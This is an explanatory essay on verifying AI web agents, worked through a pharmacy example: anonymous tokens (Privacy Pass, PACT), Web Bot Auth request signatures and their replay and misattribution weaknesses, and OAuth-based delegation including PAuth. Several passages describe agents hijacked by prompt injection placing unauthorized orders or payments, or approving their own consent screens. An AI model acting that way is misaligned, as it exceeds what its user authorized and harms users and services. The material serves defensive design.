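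Google's slides describe agents as "guilty by association" because they are automation. Anti-abuse systems are designed in large part to detect automation, because most abuse has been automated. A commercial agreement between two companies doesn't stop these systems from treating the partner's agent as suspect until they can identify its requests, for example by a signature that names the operator.

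False alarms also affect some people more than others. A picture puzzle shuts out a blind patient unless the site offers a good alternative. Someone who uses a screen reader, a keyboard or voice control may hardly move the mouse, and some assistive software presses buttons through code, which resembles the sign that identified the agents in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* The 1% error rate in the table is an average, and the rate for these patients could be many times higher. Some of them may use an agent because the website is hard for them to operate, so blocking agents takes away their means of using it.

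Detecting agents also reduces people's privacy. The typing rhythms and mouse movements that reveal an agent can also identify an individual person, as Kang and colleagues note. Browsers have responded to tracking by hiding more of their characteristics, which gives sites less information for telling agents from people. According to Mozilla, many sites now ask a first-time visitor for an email address, a login through another company or a connection without the VPN. People who protect their privacy more look more like bots, so sites treat them worse.

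### How an anonymous token works

Sites could avoid much of this if visitors could show that somebody else already trusts them, without revealing their own identity. Privacy Pass, introduced in 2018, lets visitors do this with tokens. It began as a way to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, from Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs.

Suppose a VPN company vouches for its paying customers, and one of them is a patient visiting the pharmacy. One method of making tokens uses the arithmetic of remainders. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and a few extra steps, but small numbers show the idea. The company publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps the number 7 secret.

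1. **Blinding.** The patient's browser picks a token number at random, here 2, and a random blinding factor, here 5. It multiplies 2 by 5³ to get 250, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 19. It sends the company only the 19.
2. **Issuing.** The company checks that the patient has a subscription. It signs 19 by raising it to its secret power, 7, and taking the remainder after division by 33, which is 13. It sends back 13.
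3. **Unblinding.** The browser removes the factor of 5, using division adapted to remainders, and gets 29. This is exactly the signature the company would have produced for the number 2, which it never saw.
4. **Presenting.** The browser gives the pharmacy the pair 2 and 29. The pharmacy cubes 29, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, so it knows the company signed this token.
5. **Spending.** The pharmacy adds 2 to its list of used tokens and will refuse that number next time.

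The company's records contain 19 and 13, and the pharmacy's contain 2 and 29. Comparing records would not help the company and the pharmacy identify the patient, because every token the company has signed has a blinding factor that would have turned it into 19.

The pharmacy learns which company signed the token, since it needs that company's public key to check the signature. This matters little if there is only one issuer. If thousands of websites issued tokens, each token would reveal that its holder had dealt with a particular site, and a collection of them could identify a person almost as well as a fingerprint. Privacy Pass tokens are also hard to cancel, so a site can't easily withdraw access from one visitor who misbehaves.

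### Private Access Control Tokens

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that it was working on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Shopify and the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge. Trouton (2025), of Google, had put the proposal on the agenda of a web standards group the previous December. In July 2026, *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) set out the technical design, including the roles and the messages that pass between them.

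In PACT's terms, the VPN company is an Anchor, a party that vouches for people it already deals with. The company gives the patient's browser a small number of Endorsements, which resemble the tokens above. On the patient's first visit to the pharmacy's site, the browser exchanges one Endorsement for a Credential. It proves that the Endorsement came from one of the Anchors the pharmacy trusts without revealing which one. The pharmacy acts as a Moderator, the party that sets and enforces the limit, though a small site could leave that job to an outside company.

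The Credential holds a counter, say of 100 product pages, that the pharmacy can't see. Each time the browser presents the Credential, the pharmacy asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the counter is above zero. If the answer is yes, the pharmacy sends the page and an updated Credential with the counter reduced by one. The pharmacy can't connect this visit with earlier ones, but it can still add pages for a visitor who behaves well and cut off an abusive one by not returning a Credential. A Credential works for only one request at a time, so a scraper can't use the same one in fifty windows at once.

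A scraper can get around the pharmacy's limit of 100 free pages a day by using many internet addresses. PACT partly closes this gap. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that a visitor who can make X requests per Credential and holds E Endorsements gets at most X × E requests in total. At 100 pages per Credential, a scraper with five Endorsements gets at most 500 pages, and to get more it has to obtain another subscription, phone number or account in good standing.

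PACT's design offers less than proof of personhood, which is evidence that a visitor is a real and distinct person without revealing which one. Cloudflare makes it sound like such proof by saying the tokens will let a browser "prove that a human is in the loop". A VPN subscription, for example, is scarce because it costs money, but a person or a company can buy several. TechSpot (2026) points out that nobody has yet explained what "strong knowledge of personhood", which Cloudflare says an issuer needs, will mean in practice. Mozilla makes the more modest and convincing claim that a site doesn't need to know whether a visitor is human if it can limit each visitor's requests.

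PACT therefore leaves the question of local agents open. An agent can present its user's Credential, and the pharmacy cannot tell from that alone whether the patient or the agent sent the request. If the agent misbehaves, the penalty falls on the patient's Credential. Alternatively, an operator can run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents, and the pharmacy can decide whether to accept that Anchor. Neither arrangement shows that the patient agreed to a purchase, so the pharmacy still has to check that separately.

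PACT was not yet in use when Manic (2026) reviewed it on July 31 in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*. The partners had not given a deployment date, and the July draft had only a placeholder for explaining how sites will measure abuse from each Anchor.

### Anonymous credentials for bots

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same method to software that is openly identified as a bot. A price-comparison company, for example, would register with an Anchor, which might check that the company is a real corporation or charge it $100. The company's crawler could then show the pharmacy that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is.

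One Endorsement works at any number of sites, which suits a crawler, but only once per site in a given period. To enforce this limit, the crawler must include in its proof a number computed from the Endorsement, the site's domain name and the current period. A second attempt at the same site in that period produces the same number, so the site can detect it. Other sites receive different numbers, so they can't link the crawler's visits.

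Anonymity limits what the pharmacy can do with the result. The pharmacy can cap each crawler's requests, serve crawlers a plainer version of the catalogue or admit only members of a payment scheme. It cannot keep a list of banned crawlers or audit a particular crawler's past activity. Rescorla and Barnes accept these limits because anonymity stops sites from discriminating against particular bots. They also concede that attempts to log in with stolen passwords become harder to detect, and that a bot can collect several credentials if registration is cheap. The scheme suits the product pages well, but the pharmacy has good reason to want agents to identify themselves before they access order histories.

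### Who issues the tokens and who is left out

Any such scheme gives power to whoever can vouch for people, and device makers have tried to fill that role. Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, in which a device would prove to websites that it was running approved software, but abandoned it in 2023. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, also depend on checks built into the hardware. Mozilla opposes both because they let manufacturers decide which browsers and devices can use the web.

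PACT's designers reply that any website can become an Anchor and each Moderator chooses which Anchors to trust, so a new Anchor can start without a dominant company's permission. Sites would also receive combined statistics, gathered without identifying individuals, on how much abuse comes from each Anchor's users. They could then judge a new Anchor on its record.

Despite this freedom, several features of the design push sites towards a small number of large Anchors. The pharmacy can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every new Credential the same starting allowance. Mozilla says that in practice this will be the allowance the weakest Anchor deserves. The pharmacy can raise it by dropping its weakest Anchors, but these may be the ones that serve people with few accounts and little money. Rescorla and Barnes add that bot operators will want a few credentials that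 work nearly everywhere. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that larger Moderators also have an advantage, because they see more of each visitor's behaviour. If attackers learn to buy Endorsements in bulk, sites may accept only the Anchors that are hardest to cheat, which could again be the device makers.

Some people will have no suitable Endorsement, perhaps because they use an uncommon browser or have no paid subscriptions. Mozilla says they would be no worse off than today, because they can still earn a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA or creating an account. That is true at first, but once most patients arrive with tokens, the pharmacy may grow more suspicious of the rest and give them harder puzzles. It will also have less reason to maintain a good alternative for the few who need one. Nothing in the July draft prevents this, and Schlesinger and colleagues observe that servers can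 already restrict access however they like. A blind patient without an Endorsement would have to fall back on the same picture puzzle that caused the original problem.

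## Verifying which operator sent the agent

An operator that wants services to recognise its agent can have the agent sign every request using a protocol called Web Bot Auth. Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026) traces the protocol to a Cloudflare proposal of May 2025, which an IETF working group adopted on September 1, 2026. The version from that day, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is still a draft, so details may change. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

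### Why the older methods fall short

Meunier and Major find problems with three ways the pharmacy could try to recognise an operator: by its user-agent string, by its network addresses and by a shared secret.

A user-agent string is easy to copy, and sites use it both to decide how to display pages and to identify traffic. These uses can conflict. An agent that drives Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may need to call itself Chromium so that pages display properly, even though its operator wants sites to distinguish its traffic from other Chromium traffic.

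Network addresses are harder to fake, but it's often unclear which operator is using them. Most operators rent computers from a cloud company, which publishes the addresses as its own. The operator then publishes the same addresses, and very little connects them to the operator. Cloud companies also reassign addresses, so a list that the pharmacy copied last week may now admit somebody else's software. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner.

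A shared secret is a password-like string that both the operator and the pharmacy know. It works well for a single partnership, but if an agent might visit any website, its operator would need to arrange a secret with each one before the first visit. If the operator gave many sites the same secret, each site could impersonate the agent to the others, and the operator would have to contact them all to replace it.

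Digital signatures avoid this because the pharmacy needs only the public key, which can't be used to impersonate the agent. They also work when the pharmacy and the operator have never dealt with each other.

### One signed request

Suppose a company at shopper.example runs a hosted shopping agent, and the agent wants the pharmacy's page on vitamin D.

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its own computers and publishes the public key on its website at a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The file at that path is the key directory, and it can hold several keys.
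2. The agent prepares its request and chooses which parts to sign. It must include the pharmacy's host name or the full address of the page. It must also sign the address of its own key directory.
3. The agent writes those parts into a short text, adds the time and a few other details, and signs the text with the private key. It puts the result in three headers.
4. The pharmacy reads the operator's address from the headers and downloads the key directory over an encrypted connection. It keeps a copy, so later requests don't need another download.
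5. The pharmacy confirms that the signature has not expired. It then rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a signed part on the way, the check fails.

The request looks like this, with the two longest values shortened:

```
GET /products/vitamin-d HTTP/1.1
Host: pharmacy.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://shopper.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
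    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
    keyid="poqkLGiy...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
```

The agent has signed the host name (`@authority`), the method, the path and its own Signature-Agent header. The text under the signature therefore begins:

```
"@authority": pharmacy.example
"@method": GET
"@path": /products/vitamin-d
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://shopper.example"
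```

A final line repeats the contents of Signature-Input, so nobody can extend the expiry time without breaking the signature.

| Part of the request | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent header | Gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input header | Lists the signed parts and holds the next four fields |
| created | The time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on December 5, 2026 |
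| expires | The time after which the signature is no longer valid, here one minute later |
| keyid | A fingerprint computed from the public key, which lets the pharmacy pick the right key from the directory |
| tag | Marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other systems use the same headers for other purposes |
| Signature header | Holds the signature itself |

The label `sig1` connects the three headers, which matters when a request carries more than one signature.

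A check can also be inconclusive, for example if the pharmacy can't download the directory. Meunier and Major advise services to treat such a request as neither verified nor forged and to fall back on their usual bot detection. The pharmacy should also keep any keys it has stored. Otherwise a short outage at shopper.example could lock its agents out of every site they visit. If the directory loads but no longer contains a stored key, the pharmacy should stop accepting that key.

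Downloading the directory carries some risk because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the pharmacy's network, or of a server that sends an enormous file. The pharmacy should refuse private addresses and redirects, and limit the size and duration of each download.

Many services leave all this to a company such as Cloudflare, which receives requests before they reach the service's own server. If the pharmacy does this, it has to accept the result of the check only from that company. If its server also accepted direct connections, an attacker could send a request with a forged note that the check had succeeded.

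### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds the private key matching one published at shopper.example signed these parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs shopper.example, whether the agent is harmless or whether the pharmacy should allow the request. Anyone can register a domain, including one that looks like a famous company's, and publish a key there. A pharmacy that wants to admit ChatGPT agent must already know that chatgpt.com is the right domain.

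An operator can also abandon an address the pharmacy has blocked and open another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. Signatures therefore work much better for admitting approved operators than for keeping out blocked ones.

A service can't tell from a missing signature that a request came from an agent, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either. Signing is also harder to secure for local agents, which run on the user's own computer. An operator can guard a hosted agent's private key on its own computers, but if it shipped the same key inside a program on a million laptops, somebody would soon extract it.

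Even with a hosted agent, the signature may belong to a different company from the one the pharmacy expects. Some agents run in a remote browser rented from a specialist such as Browserbase, and the browser company may sign the requests. The September draft lets both companies sign. In its example, Alice's agent signs the request first, and the remote browser then signs both the request and the agent's signature. The website checks each signature separately. If both are valid, they show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

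Amazon has a similar problem with AgentCore Browser, which rents remote browsers to companies that build agents. The service began with one signing key for all customers, so a website could not tell a careful customer's agent from a careless one's. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes Amazon's plan to give each customer a key, and in September 2026 Rijo still listed these keys as planned.

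### How someone can reuse a signature

Suppose the shopping agent signs only the host name and its own address, and sets the signature to expire after 24 hours, the longest the draft recommends. It requests the vitamin D page at 10:00. At 10:05, someone obtains a copy of the three headers. Encryption protects the headers in transit, so the copy would probably come from a leaked log or a compromised machine between the agent and the pharmacy.

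The thief can't alter the signed text but doesn't need to, because it doesn't specify a page. For the next 23 hours and 55 minutes, the thief can attach the headers to a request for any page at pharmacy.example and the signature will be valid. If the thief copies the whole catalogue, the pharmacy's log will attribute the requests to shopper.example, and the pharmacy may then slow or block the honest agent. The copied signature alone would not open an order history, since that also requires an access token.

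The agent can prevent most of this by signing more of the request and setting an earlier expiry time.

| What the agent signs | What a thief can do with a copy before it expires |
|---|---|
| Host name | Send any request to any page on that host |
| Host name, method and path | Repeat that type of request to the same page, with different search terms or content |
| Method and full address, including search terms | Repeat the request with different content |
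| Method, full address and a digest of the content | Repeat exactly the same request |

A digest is a short value computed from the content, so any change to the content produces a different value. It matters most for the vitamin order, because if the agent signs only the host name, method and path, the signature on an order for two bottles is also valid for an order for 200. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to protect.

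To stop exact repeats of a request, the agent can add a nonce, a number it uses only once, and the pharmacy can refuse any nonce it has seen before. If the pharmacy runs several servers, they need a shared record of used nonces, or the thief could use the same request once on each server. *Web Bot Auth*, Cloudflare's guide for bot operators, recommends including a nonce but says Cloudflare doesn't check it. Cloudflare relies instead on short expiry times and says a minute is often enough. A copied request could still work within that minute, which is acceptable if it only loads a product page but not if it makes a payment.

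If the pharmacy isn't satisfied with what the agent chose to sign, it can refuse the request with a 403 response and use an Accept-Signature header to ask for a stronger signature, optionally with a nonce.

### How a service can blame the wrong operator

The pharmacy stores keys to avoid downloading a directory for every request. If it files each key under its keyid alone, a dishonest operator at scraper.example can exploit this with two requests.

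The first request correctly gives scraper.example as its address, and the pharmacy downloads that directory and stores the key. The second request uses the same key but gives shopper.example as its address. The pharmacy looks up the keyid, finds the stored key and confirms that the signature is valid. It then records the request under shopper.example, the address in the header, although that company never published the key.

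The real shopper.example can't detect or stop the fraud. The pharmacy never downloads shopper.example's directory, so changing the keys there would have no effect.

The pharmacy can prevent this by storing each key with the address where it found the key. When the second request arrives, the pharmacy looks for this key under shopper.example and finds nothing. It then downloads shopper.example's directory, sees that the key isn't there and refuses to attribute the request to that company. The draft requires this paired lookup.

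### Changing keys

The pharmacy recognizes the operator by the address of its key directory, so the operator can replace its keys and still be recognized. It adds the new key to the directory, keeps the old one there for a while, and then removes it.

An operator can remove a stolen key from its directory at once, but each service will accept the key until it refreshes its stored copy of the directory. The draft's sample directory allows services to keep a copy for 24 hours. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism, so the operator can't use the protocol to warn services sooner. The pharmacy could refresh its copies every hour, but it would have to download each directory more often.

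### Agent cards and registries

When a signed request first arrives from shopper.example, the pharmacy may know only the company's web address. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each operator publish an agent card, a small file that can include the agent's name, a contact address, the name whose robots.txt rules it follows and the number of requests a site should expect. The card can also indicate whether the agent fetches pages at a user's request or crawls on its own.

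The operator writes its own card, so the pharmacy should treat its contents as unverified claims. A false claim can still be useful, because the pharmacy can act when the agent's behavior contradicts it. For example, if the card gives a limit of ten requests a second and the agent sends a thousand, the pharmacy can contact the operator or cut the agent off.

A registry is a list of addresses where a service can find these cards or keys. In its simplest form, it is a plain text file with one address per line:

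```
# Shopping agents
https://shopper.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
https://prices.example/agent-card
```

Anyone can publish such a list, for example on GitHub. A pharmacy trade association might maintain a list of shopping agents it has checked, and a member could import that list along with others. Some registries may require a login. A registry can notify its subscribers when it removes an agent, though they should then check the list itself. The proposal is less mature than the signing protocol. In the June 2026 draft, the format for limiting an agent's request rate is still undecided, and much of the privacy section is blank.

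### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's AgentCore sign their requests. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support for the protocol, according to Rijo, and Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on it. Google calls its use of the protocol experimental, signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and tells sites to keep checking network addresses as their main method of verification. The pharmacy therefore can't assume that an unsigned request labelled Google-Agent is fake.

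Cloudflare checks signatures for the many websites behind its network, but its guide dated August 27, 2026 follows an older draft. The September draft requires agents to write the Signature-Agent header with a label, as in the example above. According to the guide, Cloudflare will reject this form and accept only the bare address in quotation marks, so an agent can't satisfy both documents with a single request. Cloudflare can fix this fairly easily, and the September draft allows services to accept the older form during the change. Until it does, operators have to know which version each service uses.

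### How Cloudflare admits operators

A service that checks signatures itself can accept an operator it has never dealt with, whereas Cloudflare adds a review to the signature check. In August 2025, Cloudflare opened a signed-agents programme for agents that end users direct. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the programme's first four members as ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare has since merged it into its older verified-bots programme.

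Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself honestly and to behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable request rate and not evading site owners' preferences. An operator that uses signatures to identify its agent publishes a key directory, signs the directory with each of its keys so that nobody else can copy and register it, and submits the directory's address to Cloudflare on a form. Operators can also identify their agents without signatures, for example by publishing their network addresses and using a stable user-agent string, so a site owner who sees "verified" can't conclude that the agent signed the request.

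Cloudflare also labels what each agent does. For example, "Agent" covers visits on a person's behalf, and "Transact" covers checkout. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that all customers could manage agents as a group, separately from search and training bots.

Cloudflare can remove an agent whose traffic doesn't match its stated purpose, or whose operator leaves security flaws unpatched. If an organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, Cloudflare may remove all its bots and agents. This gives a large operator a strong reason to control every product it runs, but customers of its other products could lose access because of one badly managed product.

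### Whether lists create gatekeepers

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests but objects to Cloudflare deciding which signers are trustworthy. According to Nemethi, to get on Cloudflare's list of trusted signers in 2025, an operator had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare could also remove an agent from the list if it became inactive. A new or specialised agent therefore needed users to generate enough traffic to qualify for access, but needed access to attract those users.

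Cloudflare can also benefit commercially if sites come to treat its list as the standard one, because it supplies both websites and the users of agents. Besides its tools for websites and its wallets, it now offers identities to agents' users, as Fortune (2026) reports.

Cloudflare's answer is the open registry format. It says it wants many curators, and it has released sample code that lets a website import several registries at once. Web Bot Auth doesn't require a site to use any list, including Cloudflare's. Cloudflare has also become more open about rejections. Under the newer version of its *Verified bots* policy, rejected applicants can see the reason in their dashboard instead of having to ask customer support.

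These replies answer the objection to the protocol better than the objection to Cloudflare's position. An open format allows competing lists, but an operator gains little from being on a list that few sites use. Browserbase, which joined the programme at its launch, compares a signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many parties accept it. Many small sites will probably keep their security provider's default settings, so the provider's list will matter more to a new operator than any list on GitHub.

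Removing the review would not help much, because anyone can create an address and sign requests from it. Nemethi accepts that manual checks make the "verified" label more reliable. A fairer review could publish its criteria, set no traffic minimum and let rejected operators appeal. The pharmacy can also rely less on Cloudflare by letting unfamiliar signed agents request its product pages at a low rate, then raising the limit for those that behave well.

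### Whether identity is enough

Another objection is that the pharmacy cares less about who sent an agent than about what the agent will do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that a site can use the new identity systems to learn "who's knocking" but not whether to admit the agent. Meunier and Major would agree, since their draft leaves that decision to the service. Cloudflare similarly writes that sites' problems "require knowing intent and behavior".

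A stable identity lets a service learn from past behaviour. The pharmacy can see that shopper.example has fetched pages at a reasonable rate for six months, instead of seeing a thousand unrelated visits from changing addresses. It can also notice if the rate suddenly rises, and it knows whom to contact about a fault. This is a good reason to verify the operator of a crawler, because the operator decides what the crawler does.

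The reply is weaker when many people direct the same agent. The pharmacy learns very little about the person using the agent today from six months of good behaviour by shopper.example's other users. An agent compromised by prompt injection will also sign its requests correctly, because the attacker has changed its instructions but not its key.

Blocking the operator's address also penalises every patient who shares the agent with one abusive user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes Cloudflare's new Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies but has not named its members.

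Identifying agents more precisely can reduce their users' privacy. If every patient's agent had its own permanent key, any two sites could compare keys and work out that they shared a visitor. Meunier and Major therefore warn against tying keys to individuals and prefer keys that represent a company or an automated role. The conflict between identification and privacy also came up at the IETF's November meeting, where identifying agents was a recurring theme. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) responded by asking why services want to identify agents and what this means for the people the agents act for. A patient who wants an agent to read an order history can prove their identity to the pharmacy directly, without giving every other website the same identifier.

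## Verifying whom the agent acts for and what it may do

A signature from shopper.example identifies the company that runs a shopping agent, but thousands of patients may use that agent. Before the pharmacy opens an order history or accepts an order, it needs to know which patient the agent is acting for and what that patient has allowed it to do.

### An agent with the user's password

In the worst arrangement, which is also the easiest to set up, the patient types a username and password into the agent's settings, and the agent fills in the pharmacy's login form whenever it needs the account. The pharmacy receives the correct password and opens a session, just as it would for the patient.

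The agent now has all the patient's powers. Its instructions may cover only vitamins, but it can also read ten years of orders, change the delivery address and perhaps change the password and lock the patient out. The pharmacy can't enforce the vitamins-only limit because it was never told about it. It also can't tell from its log which orders came from the agent and which from the patient. South wants services to replace this kind of impersonation with delegation, in which the agent proves what authority it has and remains distinguishable from the user.

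The patient can stop the agent only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other program that uses it. The operator holds its users' working passwords, and a single leak could expose all of them. Many people reuse passwords, so the damage could spread to other sites. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* reports that 41% of logins on Cloudflare's network use leaked credentials. One of the company's customers asked how to tell whether somebody who logs in with the correct password is the real user. If patients share passwords with agents, the pharmacy has to consider whether each login comes from the patient, the patient's agent or a thief.

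### Granting limited access with OAuth

OAuth, the framework that defines access tokens, gives the agent a limited credential of its own. The patient's shopping agent would get one like this:

1. The agent sends the patient's browser to the pharmacy's authorization server. The link identifies the agent and lists the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as `orders:read` or `orders:create`. The link also carries a digest of a random secret that the agent has just created.
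2. The patient logs in on the pharmacy's own page, so the agent never handles the password. A consent screen names shopper.example, lists the permissions and offers a choice to allow or refuse them.
3. If the patient agrees, the server sends the browser back to shopper.example with a code that works once.
4. The agent sends the code and its random secret straight to the server. The server computes the secret's digest and compares it with the one from step 1, so somebody who intercepted only the code can't use it. If the two match, the server issues an access token.
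5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The pharmacy checks who issued the token, whether it has expired and whether its scopes cover the request.
6. After ten minutes, say, the token expires. The agent can get another by presenting a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that only the authorization server accepts. If the patient has withdrawn consent, the server refuses.

The patient can now allow one agent to read orders and another to place them, and can cut off either without changing the password.

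If a local agent controls the patient's browser, it could press "Allow" on the consent screen itself. To prevent this, the pharmacy can require a fresh login at that step, using something the agent doesn't have. The same problem arises when the patient is asked to approve a single purchase.

### Tokens that suit agents

OAuth leaves a token's contents largely to the service that issues it. A useful token for an agent might contain this:

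```
{
  "iss": "https://login.pharmacy.example",
  "aud": "https://api.pharmacy.example",
  "sub": "patient-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "https://shopper.example" },
  "scope": "orders:read orders:create",
  "exp": 1796465400,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZ..." }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The authorization server that issued the token |
| aud | The service that should accept it |
| sub | The patient |
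| act | The agent acting for the patient |
| scope | The permitted kinds of action |
| exp | The expiry time, here 10:10 UTC on December 5, 2026 |
| cnf | A fingerprint of the agent's public key |

The authorization server signs the whole token, so the agent can't add a scope or extend the expiry time.

Because the token names both parties, the pharmacy can record that shopper.example placed an order for patient 4821. It can also give the agent a lower spending limit than the patient, or block the agent without blocking the patient. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft standard for agent identity, requires each agent to have a unique identifier for this sort of authorization and auditing. The identifier can stay inside a token that only the pharmacy receives, so other sites can't use it to track the patient.

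The `cnf` field protects against token theft. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which anyone with a copy can use. Under an extension called DPoP, the agent creates a pair of keys and the server puts the public key's fingerprint in this field. With each request, the agent signs a short proof that covers the method, the address, the time and a single-use number. Somebody who copies the token from a log can't produce the proof without the private key. Like an operator's signature, DPoP doesn't protect against prompt injection.

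Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces a broad scope with a description of the act itself:

```
{
  "type": "order",
  "items": [{ "product": "vitamin-d", "quantity": 2 }],
  "max_total": "40.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The consent screen can show the patient a request to buy two bottles of vitamin D for no more than $40, and the pharmacy can refuse an order for 200 bottles. The agent needs the product, quantity and price limit before it asks for permission.

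*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by South and others, combines several of these ideas in one credential, building on OAuth and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect. The user issues a signed record that identifies the agent and its properties, states what it may do and in what context, and includes information about the user. The paper also outlines a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

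Delegation becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. If the shopping agent uses a second agent to arrange delivery, the second agent needs to choose a time slot for one order but has no reason to see the patient's other orders. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's requirements include letting a delegate pass on all or part of a permission and name someone responsible at each step. South warns that today's systems lack a clear way to narrow permissions along such a chain.

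### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol began without authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1 and required the secret-and-digest check in steps 1 and 4. If an agent calls a protected server without a token, the server returns a 401 response that points to the authorization server, and the agent starts the OAuth process there.

South recommends that the pharmacy keep its authorization server separate from the server that handles agents' calls. The pharmacy can then manage all permissions and their withdrawals in one place, and it doesn't have to write new security code for each tool it offers.

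The authorization server needs a way to identify an agent that has never connected to it before. The protocol originally relied on a feature that lets any client register itself and receive credentials. This made new agents easy to connect, but South points out that it also fills a service's records with anonymous clients. A dishonest program could register under a well-known agent's name, and a poorly designed consent screen would then show that name to the patient. In the protocol's November 2025 revision, the preferred method is for a client to identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details, much as operators do when they sign requests.

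The protocol also doesn't cover how the server gets access to other companies' systems. If the pharmacy's server needs to book a courier through another company's system, it can't forward the patient's token, because that token is valid only at the pharmacy. When South wrote in October 2025, developers were handling this with custom arrangements. South concludes that OAuth works well within a single organisation while the user is present, but may fall short when an agent works across several organisations or continues after the user has left.

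### What a scope leaves out

The scope `orders:create` allows the agent to place any order. A hijacked agent with that scope can buy 200 bottles of vitamin D or send perfume to a stranger, and either request will pass the pharmacy's check.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that finer scopes can't solve this. A pharmacy with 5,000 products, quantities from one to ten and three saved addresses would need 150,000 scopes to cover every possible order for a single product. A spending cap is simpler, but a payment under the cap may still not be one the user authorized. In the paper's example, an agent with a $500 cap isn't authorized to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

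Rich Authorization Requests work for an order that the patient can describe in advance, but not for "pay a quarter of my card balance", because nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. The service could ask the user to confirm each step once the amounts are known, but Sharma and colleagues expect people to tire of this and switch on automatic approval. South likewise worries that people who face thousands of consent screens will start to approve them by reflex.

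### Deriving permissions from the user's task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which each service works out for itself what the user's task requires. In their main example, the user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of the balance from a Chase bank account.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and the agent passes the signed text to both banks.
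2. Each bank's own language model translates the text into a short program. The bank never runs this program. Ordinary software extracts from it the calls that the bank should expect and the conditions attached to each. The paper calls the result a slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi's slice includes this call, so Citi answers with an envelope, a signed record that contains the value, 1,200, and the query that produced it.
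4. The agent asks Chase to make the payment and attaches Citi's envelope.
5. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides 1,200 by 4 to get 300. It pays only if the agent has asked for exactly $300 and named the Citi card as the recipient.

In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
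```

| What the agent sends to Chase | What Chase does |
|---|---|
| $300 to the Citi card, with Citi's signed balance of $1,200 | Makes the payment |
| $301 to the Citi card, with the same signed balance | Asks the user |
| $300 to John, with the same signed balance | Asks the user |
| $225 to the Citi card, with a signed balance of $900 | Asks the user, because the balance is not over $1,000 |
| $300 to the Citi card, with a forged balance | Rejects the call, because the signature is invalid |

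An OAuth scope for transfers would have allowed all five payments. Even if the agent is careless, hijacked or malicious, Chase won't send any other amount without asking. Chase must still stop the agent from using the same authority twice, because PAuth leaves it to each service to prevent an agent from replaying a call from another session.

This method suits the patient's original instruction, to reorder last month's vitamins and spend no more than $40. The pharmacy can look up last month's order in its own records, add up today's prices and accept an order for those items if the total is $40 or less. The method is much less suited to "Buy me some good vitamins", because the pharmacy can't calculate which vitamins are good and would have to ask the patient about whatever the agent chose.

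### How far the tests support it

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, office work, travel and shopping. For each task, they also wrote calls that a hijacked agent might make, 634 in all. Some of these calls changed an amount or a recipient, some used a tool the task didn't need, and others skipped a condition such as a budget limit.

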